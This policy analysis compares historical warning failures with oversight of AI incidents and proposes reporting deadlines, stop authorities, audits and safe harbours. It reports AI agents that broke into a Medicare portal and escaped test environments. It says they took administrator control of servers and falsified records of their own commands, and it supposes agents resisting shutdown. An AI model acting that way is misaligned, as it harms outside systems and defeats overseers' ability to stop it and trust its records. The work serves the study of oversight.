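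Cyclone Nargis killed 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008. International forecasts had accurately predicted where it would land, and India had warned Myanmar's government, but the government told the public little. The government's response failure caused a detection failure among the people in the cyclone's path. Before the drought in Somalia that began in 2010, forecasters predicted food shortages months ahead and communicated the threat well. But the two largest agencies able to deliver food had already left the country, and those that remained faced legal and reputational risks if they acted.

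Other cases fit the "response" label less well. Philippine forecasters warned of a storm surge two days before Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, but many residents did not know what the term meant. In Germany, between 29% and 35% of people surveyed after the 2021 floods had received no warning. Of those who had, 85% did not expect very severe flooding and 46% did not know what to do. These people mostly failed to detect the danger, even though forecasters had detected it.

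Officials can also misread a warning. *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action* (Scolobig, Potter and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise in which Argentina's weather service gave decision-makers the same written warning, asked each to mark the affected area on a map, and got a different map from every one of them.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues relied on secondary accounts, and some of their entries don't fully support their conclusion that response is weaker than detection. Thailand, for example, had no real-time flood warning system in 2011. In *Preparing for the unprecedented*, Golding, Potter and colleagues (2022) also found that forecasts in several floods were too coarse to predict flooding realistically from the expected rainfall, whereas in the heatwaves and winter storms they studied, officials and the public were not prepared. So the finding that response is weaker holds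 better for heat, cold and cyclones than for floods.

Forecasts were also unlikely to be missing. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that global weather models already cover everyone on Earth. Nothing comparable covers AI, so the finding may show only that once a field has nearly solved detection, most of its remaining failures are in communication and response.

### Pearl Harbor and the argument about noise

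Historians have debated this question longest in the case of surprise attacks. Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, although American intelligence had collected many hints of Japan's plans. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter concluded that the United States missed the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant" material, not because it lacked relevant material. She found plenty of evidence at the time for every wrong interpretation (Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Signals that now look like clear warnings were ambiguous in December 1941, and some were inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii.

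Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures of attack warning came mostly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, rather than from analysts missing the data. The publisher's summary of his *Surprise Attack* attributes such failures to "the disbelief of political leaders".

Dahl answers that the warnings were often too general to act on. In the months before 11 September 2001, American agencies repeatedly reported that al-Qaeda was planning something, and one briefing for the president was titled "Bin Laden Determined to Strike in US", but none of the warnings described the plot itself. According to a review from Air University Press, Dahl argues that leaders prevent attacks when they have precise tactical warning and are receptive to it. On this account, both conditions were missing at Pearl Harbor.

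This report counts disbelief as a detection failure, so Betts and Wohlstetter disagree less than they seem to. They place the same failure in different layers, Betts among the leaders and Wohlstetter among the analysts. Dahl adds a failure to sense, since nobody had the crucial detail. It would be a response failure only if leaders had believed the warning and still not acted.

Israeli leaders may have left a few warnings unheeded in October 1973. They received warnings before Egypt and Syria attacked, but hesitated to mobilise because it would hurt the economy and might encourage the other side to prepare for war. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) mentions this case in arguing that researchers should stop labelling whole episodes as warning successes or failures. Ikani instead scores three stages separately: understanding the threat, passing the warning on, and leaders' receptiveness to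 it.

| Case | Understanding the threat | Passing the warning on | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the UK | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014 (the EU) | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

The two cases with the most varied scores were weakest at different stages. In the American case, US intelligence knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic Party's network. An FBI agent phoned the party's switchboard that September and was put through to a general help desk. An employee who later took the warning doubted that the caller was from the FBI, and the party did not cooperate fully until June 2016. Before Russia annexed Crimea, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden warned their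 European colleagues in the proper forum, but many officials dismissed the two ministers as hawks on Russia.

### What the files would show on an ordinary day

After an attack, investigators search the archives for warnings and usually find some, but they rarely search the archives from days when nothing happened. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that claims that Israel had adequate warning of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 lack a benchmark to compare the warnings with, so hindsight easily inflates them.

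Ignored warnings are hard to judge without knowing how often similar reports appear on ordinary days. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack comes on one day in a thousand, and that a worrying report precedes nine attacks in ten but also appears on half of all ordinary days. Reading such a report should raise a leader's estimate of an attack that day from 0.1% to only 0.18%. An inquiry would still find ignored warnings before nine attacks in ten.

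Hindsight therefore changes the verdict most for surprise attacks, especially Pearl Harbor and 11 September, where the warnings were ambiguous or general. It matters somewhat for Silicon Valley Bank, since comparable banks had about ten open findings each and did not collapse. It matters very little for the 737 MAX, because the FAA wrote down its estimate before the second crash. It cannot account for the lost month either, because some governments acted on the same alarm at the time.

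### Alarms that came to nothing

When attacks are rare, most warnings are false alarms, even from a good warning service. Suppose a service warns before 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 1% of ordinary days. If there are ten attacks in 10,000 days, it will give nine correct warnings and about 100 false alarms, so only 8% of its warnings will be right. If mobilising would prevent all the harm from an attack, a leader should mobilise only when that harm would be at least 12 times the harm of mobilising needlessly. A leader who ignored every warning would be right about 100 times and wrong nine times, but inquiries would study only the nine.

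If false alarms were cut to one ordinary day in a thousand, 47% of warnings would be correct, and mobilising would be worthwhile even if the loss from an attack were only about twice the cost of mobilising. Better detection would then fix what had looked like a failure to respond.

False alarms also discredit the people who raise them. INSS (2024), an Israeli security research institute, illustrates this with a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that never does. After thousands of peaceful days, everyone believes the blue one. Betts reports that Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought an attack was likely in May 1973, but none came. By October he had lost so much credibility that he could not persuade his colleagues when the danger was real.

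The United States had a similar problem in 2022, when it warned in great detail that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Ikani writes that France and Germany remained unconvinced, partly because American intelligence had been so wrong about Iraq two decades earlier. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland.

This bias makes inaction look less reasonable than it was, mostly for attacks and to some extent for epidemics. WHO had declared five international emergencies between 2009 and 2019, and most countries had come through all of them without great harm. But some apparent false alarms were successes because, as Betts notes, an attacker who learns that it has lost surprise may call off the attack. If a fifth of the 100 false alarms in the example were cancelled attacks, 27% of the warnings would have been right, and leaders should have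 mobilised at a much lower threshold, when an attack would do about four times as much harm as mobilising.

### Which cases survive

People commonly remember all nine cases in this table as warnings that nobody heeded. They are well-documented episodes and not a random sample.

| Case | What weakens the verdict of "unheeded" | Verdict after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Hindsight; ambiguous signals | Detection failure |
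| Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel, 1973 | A false alarm in May; disbelief | Mixed |
| 11 September 2001 | No warning described the plot | Mostly detection failure |
| Cyclone Nargis, 2008 | Very little | Response failure by Myanmar's government |
| Drought in Somalia, from 2010 | Very little | Response failure |
| Crimea, 2014 | Officials thought the warners biased | Mixed |
| 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019 | The FAA thought its order to pilots was enough | Response failure |
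| COVID-19, February 2020 | Many governments did not understand the threat | Mixed |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Similar banks also had open findings | Mostly response failure |

Four of the nine cases still count as response failures, three are mixed, and two now count as detection failures. In those four, the warning was specific and reached a body that had the power to act and could understand it without much imagination. In the surprise attacks, at least one of these conditions was missing.

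Two other biases push the opposite way. Politicians often prefer to blame whoever should have warned them. Responsible Statecraft (2020) predicted that inquiries into the pandemic would do this by focusing on warning instead of response. Missed hazards also hide response failures, as in the AI incidents. If overseers miss 20% of hazards and ignore 20% of those they notice, then out of 100 hazards they miss 20 and ignore 16, so misses make up 56% of the disasters even though detection and response fail at the same rate. With the same 20% missed, response failures could account for two thirds of disasters only if overseers ignored half of the hazards they noticed.

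### Hazards that leave no file

Hazards that nobody ever notices don't lead to inquiries. This omission hardly matters for surprise attacks, air crashes or cyclones, because the harm is obvious even when every overseer failed to see it coming. It matters a little more for banks, since a badly run one can survive by luck and never be reviewed, and more still for epidemics. Dahl cites official findings that the coronavirus was probably spreading in the United States by late January or early February 2020, at levels too low for the surveillance systems to pick up. If it had died out there, little evidence would remain that those systems had missed it.

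Three more cases that nobody noticed or recorded would be enough to overturn a record of four response failures and two detection failures. The record is unlikely to be missing three attacks on the scale of Pearl Harbor, but it could easily be missing three AI incidents. If OpenAI had not searched its old runs, nobody would have dated, classified or counted the Medicare breach.

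## Which changes make each kind of joint failure less likely?

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it had kept records of old training and evaluation runs and chose to search them. Most proposals for better detection would make such steps mandatory, while most proposals for better response would set in advance who must act and how fast. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations to the US government that covered both detection and response, and enough time has passed to see what became of them.

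### What became of the 2024 proposals

Three of the ten proposals would help officials notice a danger. An agency would regularly interview staff at AI companies, and the government would station auditors inside the companies, as the NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Worried employees could also call a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Four more proposals concern response: a federal emergency unit, plans with "triggers" for starting emergency measures, regular drills, and a clearer division of duties among agencies. The rest cover expertise, the security of model weights and international coordination.

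The Trump administration took up part of this agenda. In *AI Incident Management*, government slides from May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote the administration's AI Action Plan as calling for AI incident response to become part of existing emergency doctrine. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

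| Proposal of 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interviews with developers' staff | No regular federal programme known |
| Staffed hotline | Channels for reports to three agencies; a White House process in design |
| Auditors inside companies | Private evaluators at OpenAI, by invitation |
| Emergency unit | The Super Intelligence Force, which cannot order a model stopped |
| Plans with triggers | Voluntary practice for developers |
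| Drills | Voluntary practice for developers; one federal exercise in 2024 |
| Clear division of duties | One official in charge of designing the reporting process |

Most existing measures therefore ask developers to prepare themselves, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to prepare. The federal exercise also did not rehearse an agent breaking out unprompted. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, CISA and private companies spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. In a breakout, the attack would come from the developer, which may hold most of the evidence, so the government and the developer would have quite different information to share than in that exercise.

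### Removing shared blind spots

On 18 September, the think tank GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara with seven proposals. Kara starts from the observation that the public learned of the recent incidents from voluntary disclosures, victims, government evaluators and independent researchers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

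Kara would extend those laws to near misses. California's office hears of an incident only after serious harm or a demonstrated rise in catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois will soon have the same gap. Suppose a fault lets agents escape their test environments ten times a year, and one escape in twenty causes serious harm. An office that receives only reports of serious harm has a 60% chance of receiving no reports that year. If developers also reported half of the harmless escapes, that chance would fall below one in a thousand.

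A near miss is hard to define. NIST, NSA and CISA describe it as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Under their definitions, the activity OpenAI's on-call staff traced on 27 June was probably already an incident, because the agents had bypassed limits on both communication and network access. The staff could still have argued that the agents' actions weren't "significant". The agencies ask developers to write severity criteria in advance, but they also say severity scores need more work.

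Another of Kara's proposals would add incidents from training, evaluation and internal use. These categories include all three dated agent cases from 2026. They also include the hazard that is hardest to see from outside, an agent that takes over only a company's own computers.

Rules on the data that developers must preserve would matter most for hazards that nobody notices at first. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the record of the Medicare breach would have disappeared on 19 July, a day before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face and well before it documented the breach. Hoefer notes that the federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs. The events of July are a good reason for this, because some of the agents falsified records of their own commands and somebody took administrator control of a server they were using.

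Independent investigations would make oversight less dependent on what the developer chooses to examine. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation even when a company reports an incident. Under such a requirement, investigators could have examined how OpenAI handled the early warnings and what its agents did inside the company after 13 July. They would still have needed OpenAI's records, so this proposal would help much less without the one on preserving data.

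Kara also wants more reliable ways to tell who an agent belongs to. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents it had thrown out on 13 July, and in the week before OpenAI realized the agents were its own, agents took over a research cluster inside OpenAI. A call to OpenAI on 13 July might have prevented that. But an identifying label helps only if the agent can't remove it. A register of the internet addresses that developers' test environments use might be more reliable, since Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's server by itself.

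The last of the detection proposals would require developers to plan repairs, with someone checking that they carry them out, and to share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an existing agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information on vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and worrying capabilities, but adds that details of how the companies use it are unclear. An agent's own misconduct could count as a vulnerability or a worrying capability, though neither category was obviously written with misconduct in mind.

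These measures mostly share what a developer already knows and do less to uncover problems it has missed. Failure to detect the Medicare breach, for example, accounted for 54 of the 92 days before senior Australian officials heard of it. The auditors whom Wasil and colleagues proposed would help more with missed problems, because they could examine raw records with different questions in mind. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would also have much less reason than METR or Redwood Research to worry about putting developers off, because the inspector needs no invitation.

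An inspector who spends years in one company may come to share its view of what is normal, which is why the NRC limits how long its resident inspectors stay at a plant. Staffing is a more immediate problem. If the European AI Office posted two inspectors at each of five developers, it would need 10 of the 36 people in its evaluation unit.

### Deciding before the emergency

A *trigger* here is a rule that names a condition, an action, the person who must take the action and a deadline. The federal practices include something close to this. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers for a control policy that sets out "intended responses to defined scenarios", infrastructure to enforce that policy automatically, and ways to block or terminate agents quickly.

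Suppose OpenAI had had a rule in June that if agents reached the internet by an unapproved route, the on-call engineer had to stop every run using that route within an hour, and only the head of security could restart them. On 27 June, nobody would have had to judge whether the behaviour was serious enough to stop a run, or justify a delay to colleagues with a release date. A narrower rule that stopped only the run in question would have left other agents free to use the same server.

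The conditions for restarting an evaluation matter as much as the decision to stop it. In July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing with the server. Under the federal practices, developers should verify and strengthen containment before resuming.

Triggers set in advance make people more willing to respond, because people commit while the downsides are still hypothetical. They also give people more time to respond. But they can't give anyone the authority to respond, and a company can suspend its own rule when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause was a trigger of this sort.

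A law can make the rule harder to suspend, but a deadline doesn't take effect just because it is written into law. The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It will require operators of essential services to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that the rule missed a statutory deadline and was delayed further. In November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A government that begins drafting a rule after an AI emergency may therefore need four years or more to put it into effect.

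### A stop switch for institutions

In the reactor studies, manual shutdown bypassed the logic that would otherwise have failed. The institutional equivalent is a body that can order a dangerous system to stop without the consent of the developer or the other overseers. It could be a regulator with emergency powers, like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded the 737 MAX by emergency order. No outside body has that power today over a model that a company uses only internally. A company could also give the power to someone on its own staff, such as a head of security who can stop any run without asking the people responsible for the product.

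In the four-overseer example with the starting inputs, somebody notices a hazard but nobody acts 19.3% of the time. Suppose a stop authority hears of every hazard that any overseer notices, has none of their reasons for hesitating, and acts 70% of the time. Joint failures then fall from 25.7% to 12.1%, or to 18.9% if warnings reach it only half the time. Either way, the hazards that nobody notices still get through.

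The comparison to a reactor's manual switch fails in several ways. First, a reactor operator can check other gauges when the automatic channels fail, while an official whose only information comes from the developer has nothing else to check. Eide and colleagues assumed that operators in much the same position as that official would fail to act half the time.

The order also has to pass through the company that the official is trying to stop. A reactor's manual switch acts directly on the breakers, and gravity or water pressure then moves the rods, but an official's order goes to a manager, who tells engineers to shut down systems that may be running in more places than the engineers know. OpenAI's staff found a stray copy of one model still running six days after the company's reported shutdown in July.

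Unlike a reactor's control rods, AI agents might resist a shutdown. Agents that had taken administrator control of a cluster might be able to keep themselves running or move elsewhere, so the switch would have to work on something they can't reach, such as a whole building's electricity supply or network connection. The developer would have to build and test that cut-off beforehand. Otherwise, a stop authority could have full legal power to order a shutdown but no working way to carry it out.

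A successful outside stop could also hide a failure of the developer's own safeguards, as the manual switch did at Salem, unless someone has to explain afterwards why those safeguards did not act first.

### Lines that somebody answers

OpenAI sent its notice about Medicare to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, although it offered in the email to brief Services Australia's security teams. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it. A duty officer at each end whose job is to pass on such news would be more reliable than a meeting between leaders.

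Wasil and colleagues emphasised the importance of who answers incident calls. Staff trained only in ordinary cybersecurity would probably have treated OpenAI's call much as the agency treated the email, as a report of a software flaw, when the important news was that an AI agent had found and used the flaw without instructions. Affected outsiders also need a way to reach developers. The federal practices ask developers to create inbound channels for them, which would have given Hugging Face somebody to call if it had known whom to suspect. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help work out how developers and governments should disclose and respond to such incidents.

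Exercises show whether a contact line works. A government could send itself a fake notice without warning and time how long it takes to reach a minister. Such a test would have revealed the once-a-day mailbox at almost no cost. A line that breaks stays broken until somebody uses it, so the frequency of tests matters. On average, a fault lasts six months before a test reveals it if tests are yearly, and about two weeks if they are monthly. Reactor staff test their trip breakers every two months for the same reason.

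Joint exercises could also help measure how often overseers fail. Nobody has these failure rates now, and a few dozen timed drills would begin to supply them. The drills would somewhat underestimate the rates, since people in a drill lose no money by pressing the switch.

### One trigger and the Medicare breach

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Despite the Bot Mutiny title, the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027.

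Australia could borrow the 72-hour limit from the American law on critical infrastructure. A developer would phone a government desk within 72 hours of recording that one of its agents may have entered an outside system without permission, even if it had not finished investigating. The desk, staffed day and night, would then have 24 hours to tell the system's owner, the cybersecurity agencies, the AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office.

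The table applies this rule to the dates in the tabled documents, on the assumption that OpenAI used the full 72 hours and that checking the flaw took about a day once someone started.

| Step | Days it took | Days with the trigger | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Record to notice | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| Notice to somebody reading it | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
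| Reading to confirming the flaw | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Confirming to telling senior offices | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 92 | 58 | 34 |

The call would have come on Saturday 15 August, so the time gained depends on the desk having staff at weekends. Senior offices would have heard on 16 August instead of about 19 September. The public might have heard soon after, instead of on 24 September, Australian time, when the prime minister revealed the breach (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). The agency could have begun fixing the hole in its website about a month earlier.

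More than three quarters of the time saved comes from the developer's deadline. The Australian end accounts for eight days, which would matter much more in an ongoing emergency.

The trigger would not have shortened the first 54 days. If OpenAI had instead done a weekly review of every run in which an agent contacted an outside computer, it would have found the breach by 26 June and saved at least 47 days, more than the reporting rule would have saved. On 27 June, the on-call staff decided not to stop the agents that had found a way into the network. They might have decided differently if they had learned the day before that another agent had broken into a government website. With both the weekly review and the reporting rule, Australia would have received its call by 29 June, twelve days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

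The estimate depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI had documented the breach "by" 12 August, so someone may have suspected it earlier, and starting the clock then would save more. Starting it with a written record also gives companies a reason not to write things down. It would be better to start it when staff have good reason to suspect a breach, though that moment is harder to prove.

### Reporting and punishment

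A company that reports an incident may have to pause its work, pay a fine or defend a lawsuit. A company that stays silent risks a penalty only if somebody finds out. Leaving reputation aside, reporting is cheaper when it costs less than the penalty for silence times the chance of discovery. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, so if a company thinks the chance of discovery is 10%, reporting is cheaper only when it costs less than $100,000. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is €600 million, which raises that limit to €60 million.

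An automatic stop makes reporting more expensive. If every reported escape led to a month's pause, and a company had a 10% chance of being caught hiding one, the penalty for hiding it would have to be ten times the cost of the pause before reporting became the cheaper choice. The incentive to report is weakest for incidents that never leave the company, since no victim can reveal them. A milder response, such as stopping one run for a day, costs little, so a rule can require it on weak evidence, and a company loses little by admitting that the condition was met.

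Kara suggests piloting *safe harbours*, rules that protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also argues for them, on the grounds that developers hold back whatever adds to their legal exposure. It also describes a bond that developers pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

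Under a safe harbour that has existed for decades, American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a body without enforcement powers as one of the main design questions. The aviation arrangement looks right for near misses, but reports of live hazards need a different recipient, one who can stop them.

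A safe harbour for companies could leave victims worse off if it covered liability for the harm itself. Parnes (2026) complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal practices already leave victims dangerously exposed. The safe harbour in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* covers only liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. A government could keep a company's report out of court and still let Services Australia or Hugging Face sue over the break-in using other evidence. It could also limit protection to companies that met the deadline, which OpenAI missed by 26 days under the Medicare trigger.

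Australia will soon have to face this conflict between candid reporting and prosecution. According to Bot Mutiny, the review that recommended considering mandatory reports also raised options for a "failure to prevent" offence. If both were adopted, each candid report would be evidence for a prosecutor. Making prompt reporting a defence would avoid this, but it would also let some careless companies escape the charge.

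### Mistaken and captured stops

A stop authority will sometimes stop a system that was safe. American Westinghouse reactors had about 150 unplanned shutdowns a year between 1984 and 1995, and the industry tolerated them, partly because staff knew how to restart. An AI company that doesn't know how long a stop will last, or what would end it, will probably fight each one in court. Frequent mistakes would also make people doubt the next order, as happened with Israel's chief of staff in 1973.

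The authority may also be biased. Officials who hope to work for a developer may never stop it, and a government could use the power against a company it dislikes. Giving the decision to one person makes both problems more likely.

Reactors use voting to handle a similar problem. The system shuts the plant down when two of four channels agree, so one bad channel can't cause or prevent a shutdown on its own. Suppose an official wrongly stops a safe system 5% of the time and fails to stop a dangerous one 20% of the time. The table compares one such official with panels of three who decide independently.

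| Who decides | Safe system stopped | Dangerous system not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% |

A panel that needs two of its three members to agree does better than a single official on both counts. A company or minister would have to capture two members, which is harder if different institutions appoint them. The gain shrinks if all three read the same briefing from the developer. Reaching a second member at night also takes time, so the panel might let any one member order a short stop and require two to extend it.

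A short stop does less damage if it was a mistake, but it can also end too early. A company could wait out a 72-hour order without finding the cause of the problem. OpenAI's own pause of its cybersecurity evaluations in July lasted about two days, and its agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.
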